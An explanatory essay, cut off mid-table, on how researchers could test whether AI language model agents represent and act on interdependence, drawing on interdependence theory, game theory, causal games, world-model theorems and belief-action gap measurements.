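# Testing whether AI agents represent interdependence and act on it

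## What is interdependence, and why test whether an AI agent grasps it?

Agents are interdependent when each one's outcomes or choices depend on what the others do, either directly or through their shared surroundings. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists use the idea to explain how couples and groups get along, and engineers use it to design robots that work beside people. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also take actions. They send messages, spend money and edit files that people and other programs rely on, and they are affected in turn by what those people and programs do. Researchers can test whether a language model takes this into account, but simply asking the model is less conclusive than it might seem.

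### Four kinds of dependence

Ana and Ben are housemates who share a car. On Mondays, Ana drives Ben to the station on her way to work. If she oversleeps, he misses his train, and if he dawdles, she is late. This is outcome dependence, where one agent's result changes with another's action.

Now suppose Ana brings the car back on Sunday with an empty tank, and Ben, annoyed, stops refuelling it. This is response dependence, in which one agent's future choices change with another's action. Ana benefited on Sunday but will be worse off over the following month, so anyone who looked only at Sunday's result would miss the dependence.

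The tank also links Ana and Ben when neither is annoyed. Every kilometre Ana drives leaves less fuel for Ben, even if they never speak and she doesn't know he needs the car on Tuesday. This is shared-environment dependence, in which agents affect one another through a resource or place they all use. It overlaps with outcome dependence because having less fuel limits Ben's journey. It is worth naming separately because the agent has to watch the shared resource (here, the fuel gauge) rather than the other person, and because the harm may come late or be spread thinly across many users.

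Correlated choice differs from the other kinds of interdependence because neither party influences the other. Ana and Ben both read the same motoring column, which advises filling up only when the warning light comes on, so both habitually leave the tank low. They choose alike because they learned from the same source, as two AI agents may when they share a model or training. This strains the definition of interdependence, because Ben would keep his habit if Ana changed hers. But an agent that overlooks correlated choice will predict others badly. Ana leaves the tank low and trusts Ben to have filled it, a mistake she could have caught by thinking about her own habits.

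Any of the three kinds of dependence that involve real influence can be one-sided. If Ana gives Ben lifts and needs nothing from him, he depends on her, but they are not interdependent. Interdependence requires each to depend on the other, though not necessarily equally.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out interdependence theory in a 1959 book on the social psychology of groups. Its core idea, as Machia presents it in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships*, is that partners' actions affect each other's outcomes. People who cooperate can pool time and resources and get more than either would alone, but the same dependence makes them vulnerable to a partner who does not care about their needs. To predict what two people will do, the theory starts with how their outcomes depend on each other. Machia adds that recent work gives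 growing weight to how each person interprets the situation. The distinction between the situation and a person's interpretation of it also applies to AI agents, since an agent's actions can affect someone else's outcomes whether or not the agent recognises it.

The roboticists Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) came to the idea of interdependence in *Coactive Design* because they wanted robots that behave as teammates. They found that dividing a job into pieces and assigning them does not capture what makes work joint. In their account, an entity depends on something when it lacks the knowledge, skill, ability or resources an activity requires, and interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies. Managing one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person with a guide dog gets help finding the way but now needs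 to control where the dog leads.

Johnson and colleagues also separate "hard" dependencies, without which the joint activity cannot happen, from "soft" ones, which offer a chance to do it better. Examples of soft dependencies include telling a colleague "I'm running late" and warning someone to watch their step. From observation rather than measurement, the team suggests that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies. To support either kind, teammates must be able to observe one another's status, predict one another's actions well enough to rely on them, and direct one another when necessary. The definition presupposes a joint activity, so it excludes two rivals bidding at an auction, even though each one's result depends on the other's bid. The wider definition, in terms of outcomes and choices, includes them.

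A far older source is the Buddhist teaching of dependent arising, often translated as dependent origination. *Dependent Arising* (Jones, 2024) summarises it as the teaching that phenomena arise on causes and conditions, and cease when those cease. The standard formula begins "This being, that becomes" and adds that if this is not, that does not become. Early texts apply it to twelve links that lead from ignorance through craving to ageing and death. Usually each link conditions the next, but in *Sheaves of Reeds*, an early discourse, the monk Sāriputta describes two that support each other. Consciousness and "name-and-form" (roughly, an individual's mental functioning and physical existence) are like two sheaves of reeds leaning together, and if either is removed, the other falls.

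It would be a mistake to treat the Buddhist teaching of dependent arising as a general theory of interacting agents. Jones warns that presenting it as a scientific law of causation dates from the nineteenth century, and that for the Buddha and much of the later tradition it concerned how suffering arises and how it can end. Sangiacomo (2025), in *Conditionality (idappaccayatā) in the Pāli Discourses of the Buddha*, denies that the relation is causal at all. Scholars also disagree about the teaching's scope. Anālayo, in *Dependent Arising and Interdependence*, argues against confining it to the workings of the mind, and cites a passage about a house that depends on timber, vines, grass and clay.

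Anālayo draws a distinction that does transfer, while correcting a group of psychologists who had treated two ideas as one. Early Buddhist texts deal in specific conditions, whereas the idea that everything depends on everything else came later, above all in the Huayan school. An apple tree needs a seed and moisture, but not the computer on which Anālayo wrote the article. Ana has a reason to stop for petrol if she knows that Ben needs ten litres on Tuesday and there are four in the tank, but not if she knows only that everything is connected. A specific dependence is also something anyone can test, using the negative half of the formula, by removing the condition and seeing whether the thing that depends on it goes too.

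### How team tasks differ

Organisation theorists have a finer vocabulary for dependence at work. James Thompson distinguished three types in 1967, and later writers added a fourth.

- In pooled dependence, members work separately and their results add up. A cross-country team's score combines the placings of runners who never have to help one another.
- In sequential dependence, one member's output is the next one's input. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, take their example from Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup: one player puts an onion on the counter, and the other can then pick it up.
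- In reciprocal dependence, the reliance runs both ways, as when a writer and an editor pass a draft back and forth and each round of work starts from the other's last one.
- In team-based dependence, everyone works on the same thing at once and adjusts continually. Four people carrying a piano downstairs are a fair picture of it.

The type of task is only part of what binds a group. Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne (1993), in *Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups*, compared how groups performed under all four types, and their model is based on how task, goals and feedback combine. A later meta-analysis, *Structural interdependence in teams* (2015), traces the many definitions in this literature to two main constructs, task interdependence (roughly, how the work ties members together) and outcome interdependence (roughly, how the results do). If the cross-country runners shared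 a bonus, their results would tie them together, but their running would be as separate as before.

Johnson and colleagues find Thompson's types relevant to human-machine teams but too coarse for close collaboration. The soup kitchen example supports this. In some layouts neither player can finish without the other, but in others one player could cook and serve everything while the partner stands idle, and the score might be much the same as if they had worked together. Because a good team score need not mean that the players depended on each other, Biswas and colleagues count "constructive interdependence", pairs of actions in which one agent enables the other and the result serves the shared goal.

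### Agents, policies and games

A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A language model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model receives a description of the situation and a goal, then writes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. This loop allows a model that only produces text to do things like empty a tank.

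A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state an agent might be in. A simple program's policy may fit on a page, but nobody has written down the policy of a language model agent, so researchers learn about it by watching what the agent chooses.

The setting in which policies meet is a game, in the mathematician's sense, which covers any situation where several agents choose and the choices jointly matter. Biswas and colleagues use a two-player Markov game, which has four ingredients: a set of states S; a set of actions for each player, A₁ and A₂; a transition function T(s, a₁, a₂), which gives the next state; and a reward R(s, a₁, a₂). A policy is then a function π₁: S → A₁ for one player and π₂: S → A₂ for the other. Their players share a single reward because they form a team. If each player has a reward of its own, R₁ and R₂, the same notation shows where the four kinds of dependence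 sit:

- Outcome dependence: R₁ varies with a₂, so player 1's reward changes with player 2's action.
- Shared-environment dependence: T takes both actions as inputs, so both players must live with a next state that either of them may have altered.
- Response dependence: the next state includes a record of a₁, and π₂ gives a different action because of it.
- Correlated choice: π₁ and π₂ are the same function, or nearly, so similar states yield similar actions with no influence between the players.

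When each player moves only once, a payoff table is enough. It lists one player's options down the side and the other's along the top, and each cell holds what both players get. The most famous such table is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. With illustrative numbers:

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 1 year; B: 1 year | A: 10 years; B: goes free |
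| A confesses | A: goes free; B: 10 years | A: 5 years; B: 5 years |

If B stays silent, A does better by confessing (no prison instead of one year). If B confesses, A still does better by confessing (five years instead of ten). The same is true for B. So if both suspects follow their own interest, they both confess and serve five years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

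If the suspects play the game only once, it has only outcome dependence, because A cannot work out A's prison sentence without knowing B's choice. If the same pair plays repeatedly, the game also has response dependence, because a confession in one round may bring retaliation in a later one. If both suspects were copies of one deterministic program and received the same input, they would always make the same choice, so only two of the four outcomes could occur. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a player should stay silent for that reason.

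Predicting another player usually takes some theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and knowledge to others. Ana uses it when she works out that Ben, who has not looked at the gauge, believes the tank is full. She needs theory of mind to foresee his annoyance, but she could manage the fuel just by looking at the gauge.

### Why fluent talk settles little

Sermons, ecology textbooks, management handbooks and lectures on the prisoner's dilemma often discuss interdependence. A network that has learned to continue such text will write well about the subject whether or not anything inside it tracks who depends on whom in the case at hand. Fluent writing is therefore weak evidence of such tracking, and even a flawless analysis of the table above could be recitation.

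This doubt matters in practice. An agent that explains mutual reliance well and then brings the car back with an empty tank is arguably worse than one that never raised the subject, because the explanation gave its owner some reason to trust it. The doubt also applies to the more ambitious hope that an AI which understood its interdependence with others would become benevolent. Testing that claim first requires a way to distinguish agents that understand interdependence from those that only talk about it.

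Researchers can also test an agent without relying on what it says, by recording its neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing an input. They can then train a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a particular fact from those activations. For the shared car, a researcher would train the probe on the model's activations for many short stories, some in which the remaining fuel covers Ben's trip and some in which it does not, and then check whether the probe can sort new stories from the activations alone.

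There are three kinds of test for whether an agent represents a dependency. In a report test, the tester asks the agent about the dependency, such as what will happen to Ben on Tuesday if nobody buys petrol. In an action test, the agent faces a situation where the dependency determines the right choice. For instance, the agent is in charge of the car on Sunday night, there is a petrol station on the route, and only the household calendar mentions Ben's trip. In an internal test, the tester reads the model's activations, or alters them to see whether the agent's answers and choices change.

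## What would an agent have to model?

To test an agent's reports, actions or internals, a tester needs a right answer to compare them with, and so must first work out what there is to know about the dependency. This includes the payoffs, but an agent may also have to know how the other party responds to the agent, and sometimes what the other party expects the agent to do.

### One payoff table, two partners

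An invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows why knowing the payoffs is not enough. Two agents share a machine for ten rounds. In each round both choose at the same moment between light and heavy use, and heavy use gets more work done at the other's expense. The points for one round are:

| | Partner goes light | Partner goes heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes light | Agent 3; partner 3 | Agent 0; partner 5 |
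| Agent goes heavy | Agent 5; partner 0 | Agent 1; partner 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with points instead of prison years, so heavy use earns more points in any single round, whatever the partner does.

Now give the agent one of two partners. The copier goes light in round one and after that repeats the agent's previous move. The other partner goes light every time. Three plans earn the agent these totals:

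| Agent's plan | Against the copier | Against the always-light partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always light | 30 | 30 |
| Always heavy | 14 | 50 |
| Light for nine rounds, then heavy | 32 | 32 |

Against the copier, always going heavy earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the next nine. The best plan is to go light until the last round and then go heavy, because the copier can no longer respond. Going heavy earlier gains at most 2 points and loses at least 3 in the next round. Against the partner that always goes light, going light earns 2 points less per round than going heavy.

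So an agent that knows the payoff table also needs a model of the partner's response to know how to act. This model predicts what the partner will do next for each action the agent might take now.

The agent can get that model while giving up few points. Suppose it goes heavy in round one and light in round two. If the partner goes heavy in round two, it is the copier, and the agent ends with 31 points by playing the best plan from there. If the partner stays light, the agent goes heavy from then on and ends with 48. An agent that thinks the two partners equally likely can expect 39.5 points this way. It can expect only 32 if it commits in advance either to going heavy throughout or to staying light until the last round.

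An agent can score well without such a model. If it goes light out of habit, it still earns 30 of a possible 32 points against the copier. The habit shows only when the partner changes, so a good action test varies the partner and keeps the payoff table fixed.

### Drawing who depends on whom

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents a diagram called a causal game. Unlike a payoff table, it can show who sees what and how one agent's habits shape another's. Chance nodes stand for things no agent chooses, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for what each agent gets. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause, while an arrow into a decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses.

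The running example is a job market. Chance determines whether a worker is hard-working or lazy, and the worker decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system has access to the worker's education but not temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

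This diagram leaves out why the parties behave as they do. Workers may go to university only because the firm hires graduates, and the firm may hire graduates only because hard workers go to university. To show this, Hammond and colleagues add an extra node behind every node in the game. The node behind a decision holds the agent's decision rule, which is its policy for that single decision and gives the probability of each action given what the agent knows at that point. The node behind a chance or utility node holds its probabilities or payoffs. The enlarged diagram is called a mechanised graph. An arrow from one of the extra nodes into a decision rule's node means that the agent takes the first node's contents into account when choosing that rule.

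One of these arrows belongs if changing the extra node it starts from, with the others held fixed, can change which rules are rational for the agent. The modeller decides what counts as rational, which may be the best reply to everyone else or just a reply that is good enough. If the worker and the firm both play best replies, each one's rule matters to the other's, so arrows run both ways between the two rule nodes. But the firm's payoffs do not matter to a worker who already knows the firm's rule, so an agent that knows how its partner responds does not also have to model why.

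Each kind of dependence has its own pattern in these diagrams:

- Outcome dependence is a path of arrows from one agent's decision to another agent's utility. In every round of the machine game, an arrow runs from the partner's decision to the agent's points.
- Shared-environment dependence is a path of that sort that passes through a chance node which several agents affect. A fuller drawing of the machine would include its wear, with arrows coming in from both agents' decisions and going out to both agents' later points.
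- Response dependence is a path from one agent's decision to another agent's later decision, as when the copier sees a heavy round and goes heavy in the next.
- Correlated choice has no path between the decisions at all, only a common cause behind the two rule nodes. Hammond and colleagues' definition provides no node for shared training, because each extra node stands behind some node of the game, but a modeller could add one with an arrow into both rules.

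Response dependence is the hardest of these to read off a diagram. The always-light partner may see the agent's last move, as the copier does, and then both partners have the same arrow. The arrow means that a partner could react, but whether it does depends on the contents of its rule node. Learning only the shape of the diagram would therefore not help an agent choose between light and heavy use.

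A partner can also respond at a deeper level, by choosing its rule in response to the agent's rule. The copier reacts to the agent's moves, but its own rule is fixed, so no arrow enters its rule node. A partner that studied the agent's habits before deciding whether to copy would be choosing its rule. An agent has to model more to predict this second partner, because a change in the agent's general conduct may change how the partner reacts to any particular move.

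### Changes that others can see

The difference between reacting to a move and revising a rule matters most when somebody changes the game. Hammond and colleagues call the change a post-policy intervention if it comes after the agents have settled on their rules, so they keep following those rules. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents learn of the change before they settle on their rules and may choose different ones.

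Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. The game between the worker and the firm then has several Nash equilibria, in which each side's rule is a best reply to the other's. In one, every worker goes to university and the firm hires graduates, which gives the worker 3.5 points on average. In another, nobody goes and the firm hires people without degrees, which gives the worker 5.

Now someone forces every worker to attend. The firm's hiring system has no information about this, so its rule stays the same. If the rule is to hire graduates, the worker still gets 3.5 on average. If the rule is to reject them, the worker pays for the degree, gets no job and ends with −1.5.

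Hammond and colleagues' visible change is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it can't infer a worker's temperament from a degree. Hiring everyone then earns the firm an average of 0.5 points per worker, while rejecting everyone loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone. The workers' average payoff rises to 4.25. We can use the same payoffs to work out what would happen if the firm did not know about the lottery. A firm that had been hiring only graduates would continue to do so, leaving half the workers without a job, and the workers' average would fall to 1.75. The 2.5-point difference comes entirely from whether the firm knows about the lottery.

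When an owner rewrites an AI agent's instructions, other parties that learn of the change may deal with the agent differently. Those that don't will keep their old rules until the agent's behaviour reveals the change. To predict the effects of changing its own conduct, the agent has to know who can see the change. Similarly, a researcher who secretly swaps an agent's partner halfway through an experiment is running a different test from one who announces the swap.

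### Does competence require a model?

The habitually light agent did well without a model because it faced one partner and one task. To do well on a wider range of tasks, an agent might need a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a single agent in an environment.

Their environment has a set of states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that:

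- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions;
- the probabilities never change (the environment is "stationary");
- the agent always sees which state it is in, and its policy involves no randomness.

The agent receives goals made of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next moment. A goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or". Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem requires the agent to meet a regret bound, which means that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy.

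From the policy of any agent that meets this standard, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error no larger than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a true probability of 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value at depth 101 and within about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have an accurate model if it meets the bound for goals of sufficient depth.

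The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely the machine is to jam under heavy use, and the true chance is 0.3. The researcher gives the agent a goal that involves returning to the idle machine and using it heavily 100 times. The agent can achieve the goal by making one opening move and having the machine jam at most r times, or by making a different opening move and having it jam more than r times. Its first action therefore shows which outcome it is aiming for. A competent agent will aim for "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. The best policy switches at r = 30, the median number of jams, and dividing that by 100 gives the probability. The researcher never has to run the machine or look inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch at a somewhat lower or higher r, which is why the error depends on δ.

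Richens and colleagues also show that the result doesn't extend to agents that only pursue goals one step ahead. Even if such an agent is optimal, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Similarly, an agent in the machine game that cares only about the current round can go heavy every time without predicting its partner's move, because heavy use has a higher payoff against either move.

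They also tested the method on agents that don't meet its assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

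For interdependence, the theorem's main weakness is that its error bound is too loose for rare events. If a partner retaliates after one heavy round in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent may therefore satisfy the theorem while treating retaliation as impossible. The theorem also establishes only that the information is present in the policy. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show the agent using a model to plan, and internal tests are needed to determine whether anything inside the network amounts to a representation.

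A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), removes two of the assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The betting method requires this limit because an agent allowed to do only half as well as the best policy could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would then reveal nothing. Below the limit, the estimate still converges as goals get deeper, but the error bound is looser and grows indefinitely as δ approaches one half. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough for agents that do not randomise, whereas the original proof used goals with a vast number of them.

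The extension to agents that cannot see the full state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. After its first move it can act at random without lowering its chance of success, because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead. If all states look alike, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Real agents mostly get goals about things that they or their users can check, so this version of the theorem is less relevant to them than its title suggests.

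### Partners that learn

Both papers treat everything outside the agent as environment. This works for some partners, such as the copier. If the machine game continues forever and the state records the agent's last move, the copier's next move follows from the state by a fixed law, and the agent can move between states at will. The theorem then applies, so the policy of an agent that is competent at deep goals must encode how the copier responds.

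A partner that holds a permanent grudge violates one of the assumptions, because after a single heavy round, no sequence of actions leads back to a state in which the partner goes light.

A partner that learns violates the assumption that the probabilities never change. It might answer heavy use with heavy use 10% of the time in the first week and 90% of the time in the tenth, so there is no single probability to recover. One possible solution is to count the partner's memory as part of the state, since the rule for how it changes may stay the same. But the agent usually cannot see its partner's memory, and although Cifuentes allows for hidden states, the goals would have to refer to that memory directly. The betting method also depends on repeating the same trial many times, and a partner that never forgets never returns to an earlier state.

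Suppose someone used the method anyway on an agent that correctly foresees its partner's chance of retaliating rising steadily from 10% to 90% over 100 trials. The agent would expect about 50 retaliations and switch its bet near r = 50, just as it would if it foresaw a constant 50% chance. The method would capture the average chance but not the trend, which the agent needs to decide when to stop going heavy.

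So the theorem does not apply here as stated. An agent that did well over long periods against many different learners would plausibly still need some model of how they learn, but neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes proves this.

### An agent inside its own predictions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that an agent's partners may also be learning. Model-free reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the past. This works if the future resembles the past, but other agents change their behavior as they learn. Meulemans and colleagues want agents to choose actions based on what they predict will happen.

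Predicting a partner can require an agent to predict itself. The copier is easy in this respect because it looks only at moves already made. A partner that goes light only when it expects the agent to go light is harder to predict. The agent has to work out what the partner expects, but a well-informed partner's expectation depends on what the agent will do, which in turn depends on the agent's prediction of the partner. Some earlier training methods estimate how an agent's actions will affect what others learn, but according to Meulemans and colleagues, they often assume that those others are not making the same estimate in return.

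Their solution is to put the agent into its own model of the world. In the usual approach, an agent holds beliefs about an environment and treats its own policy as something outside it. Their "embedded" agent holds beliefs about universes, where a universe λ is a hypothesis about how the whole history unfolds, including the agent's own actions. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and predicts with the weighted average, ρ. After taking action a following history h, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

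w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The agent then updates in a similar way on what it observes. A universe gains weight if it gave the agent's action a higher probability than the average across universes did, so the agent learns about the world from its own actions as well as from its observations.

Correlated choice can affect the agent's decision. In a single round of the machine game, the agent might think there is a chance c that its partner will make the same choice, perhaps because both run the same model. Going light is then worth 3c points on average, and going heavy is worth c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 4c. Going light is better when c exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If the partner is an exact copy of the agent, c = 1, so going light earns 3 points and going heavy earns 1.

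This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which not everyone accepts. The theory evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. It treats the agent's choice like an intervention in a causal game that cuts the arrows leading into the decision, so the choice is no evidence about the partner and going heavy is always better. Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential view because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal view rules out, and because it fits the way today's large predictive models work, by estimating conditional probabilities. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks the cooperation is a mistake. A tester who wants to know whether an agent handles correlated choice correctly has to choose between the two views or report results under both.

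Meulemans and colleagues' proofs depend on a condition called a grain of truth, which requires the agent to give positive weight, however small, to the universe it is actually in. If it does, a classic theorem guarantees that its predictions converge on the true probabilities as the history grows. The theorem doesn't require the world to be stationary, so the agent's partners can be learning too.

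The condition is hard to meet when agents model one another. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might be following. The first agent works out its best policy, which may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that one restarts the process. Avoiding this requires a set of hypotheses rich enough to contain the agents that reason with it. Earlier researchers had found such a set for agents that treat themselves as outside the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one also exists for embedded agents, and that it includes every universe a computer program could generate. They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth end up close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best reply given its beliefs, including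 its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

These idealised agents weigh every computable universe by exact Bayesian updating, which no real system could do. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to language models, since a network trained on records of agents at work also predicts actions and observations in one stream. But such a network learns by small numerical adjustments on batches of separate episodes, and it may fit the recent past too closely to anticipate changes in a partner. They say it is an open problem whether this kind of training can produce the forward-looking prediction that the theory guarantees. The guarantees also do not cover agents that improve their choices by writing out their reasoning, as many language model agents do.

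Even the idealised agents can keep a false belief, because convergence concerns only the history that an agent's own actions produce, and the agent may never try the action that would correct the belief. In the machine game, an agent convinced that one heavy round will bring disaster stays light for all ten rounds. It never discovers that its partner would have stayed light anyway, and it earns 30 points when it could have earned 50. Embedding can make this problem worse, because the agent may take its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any fixed policy without randomness is the agent's best response under some beliefs of this kind. Trying actions at random is one remedy, but outside a game, a random action can do damage that the agent cannot undo.

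## How can an agent know of a dependency and not act on it?

An agent may predict its partner correctly and still choose badly. Its choice depends on what it believes about the situation (including how others will respond), how much it values each outcome, and how it turns those beliefs and values into an action. Any one of these can go wrong even if the other two are sound.

### Three reasons for an empty tank

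Ana brings the car home on Sunday with almost no petrol in it, and Ben misses his trip on Tuesday. There are several possible explanations:

- Belief: Ana had not looked at the calendar, so she didn't know about the trip.
- Value: she knew about the trip and the tank, but getting home ten minutes earlier mattered more to her.
- Decision: she knew, and she wanted Ben to have the fuel, but she drove past the petrol station anyway.

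Someone who sees only the fuel gauge can't tell which of these happened, though the remedies differ. Telling Ana about the trip would help only if she hadn't known about it. If she knew and didn't care, Ben would have to give her a reason to care. If she knew and cared but simply drove past the petrol station, a reminder near it might be enough.

A language model agent can fail at the belief stage in more than one way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) distinguishes forming a belief about another player from updating it during the game, and treats acting on that belief separately.

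An agent can also do the reverse and act well without a model, like the one that goes light out of habit in the machine game. Ana may fill the tank every Sunday night because her parents always did. If Ben's trip moves to Sunday morning, she will still fill it on Sunday night, even with the new date on the calendar in front of her.

### Knowing is not caring

An agent can know that its actions affect others and not care about them. In the machine game, an agent that wants only points for itself and is sure its partner always goes light will go heavy in all ten rounds, ending with 50 points while its partner gets none. The agent fully understands the dependence, yet its partner would have been better off, with 30 points, if the agent had known nothing about it and gone light to be safe.

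How much an agent cares about its partner's points is part of its values. Suppose the agent counts each of its own points as 1 and each of its partner's points as w. Against the always-light partner, going light throughout is worth 30 + 30w, and going heavy is worth 50, so light is better when w is above 2/3. Two agents may have identical beliefs and still choose differently because one's w is just above 2/3 and the other's is just below.

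One might object that agents who truly depend on one another have selfish reasons to be considerate. But such reasons last only as long as the partner can respond, so they are missing in the last round against the copier and in every round against the always-light partner. A tester can use both cases to separate prudence from concern:

| Agent | Copier, rounds 1–9 | Copier, round 10 | Always-light partner |
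|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with a good model | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
| Caring (w above 2/3), with a good model | Light | Light | Light |
| Light by habit, with no model | Light | Light | Light |

The caring agent and the habitual one behave the same way in every column. A tester can tell them apart only by changing what helps the partner. Suppose a modification makes the machine cool down under light use, which spoils the partner's work but doesn't affect the agent. A caring agent that knows this will switch to heavy use, while a habitual one will continue with light use.

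Researchers can also change an agent's values without changing the facts of its situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports on language model agents labelled fair, greedy or selfless. The fair agents opened with a fair proposal in 848 of 900 games, the greedy agents with a greedy one in 896 of 899, and the selfless agents with a generous one in 740 of 899. But a label like "greedy" is close to an instruction about what to propose, so the result is weak evidence of what a model values when nobody has assigned it a character.

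### Measuring the gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give a way to separate the cost of not knowing from the cost of not acting on what one believes. Let q(s) be the probability that the agent's belief gives to situation s, and let Q(s, a) be the value to the agent of taking action a in that situation. The regret of an action is how much less it is worth than the best action in the same situation. Since the agent may be unsure which situation it is in, they average the regret over its belief. Writing E for that average, the expected regret of action a is

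Δ = E[max Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over all available actions a′. This splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

- R = max E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)] is the belief-action gap. It compares the agent's action with the single action that is best on average, given the same uncertain belief.
- I = E[max Q(s, a′)] − max E[Q(s, a′)] is the value of perfect information. It is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning the true situation before choosing.

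In the machine game, suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its partner is the copier and a 0.3 chance that its partner always goes light. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the agent can choose between only two plans and wants only its own points.

| | Copier (0.7) | Always-light partner (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always light | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always heavy | 14 | 50 | 24.8 |
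| Better plan for each partner | 30 | 50 | 36 |

Without further information, the agent does best by going light, which averages 30 points. If it could learn who its partner was before starting, it could average 36, so I is 6. An agent that goes heavy averages 5.2 points less than one that goes light, so its R is 5.2 and its expected regret is 11.2.

An agent that goes light has an R of zero, so its decision step is sound. Its expected regret is still 6 because it lacks information, and it should be willing to trade up to 6 points for that information. More information would be a poor way to reduce a positive R, because an agent with a positive R already has what it needs to see that light is the better plan.

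The result depends on whether the tester has estimated the agent's belief correctly. Going heavy becomes the better plan once the agent's probability for the copier drops below 5/9, or about 56%. If the tester estimates that probability at 0.7 but the agent's is 0.5, the tester will see a belief-action gap when the agent goes heavy, even though the agent is acting on its belief.

R depends just as much on what the agent values. For an agent that cares equally about both parties' points, going light would be worth 60 against either partner. Going heavy would be worth 23 against the copier (14 for the agent and 9 for the copier) and 50 against the always-light partner, for a weighted average of 31.1. The value of perfect information falls to zero, because light is now the better plan in both cases, and R for going heavy rises from 5.2 to 28.9. A small R therefore does not mean that an agent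 is considerate, since a selfish agent that takes 50 points from a partner it knows to be always light has an R of zero.

One way to learn an agent's belief is to ask for it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) sets out a scoring rule that counts an action as consistent only if it is a best response to the belief the model stated. If the model mentions several possibilities, the rule weights them by the model's own phrases about how likely each one is. For example, an agent that thinks there is a 52% chance its partner is a copier averages about 31.3 points by going heavy and 30 by going light. A scorer who recorded only "thinks the partner is a copier" would wrongly call the heavy choice inconsistent.

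### One model in a maze

Okcu and colleagues estimated R for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, without relying on asking it questions. The model moved through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the team also made the model choose a move at each step before doing any reasoning.

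They estimated the model's beliefs with probes that read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its activations. For its values they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. The averages over all decisions were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
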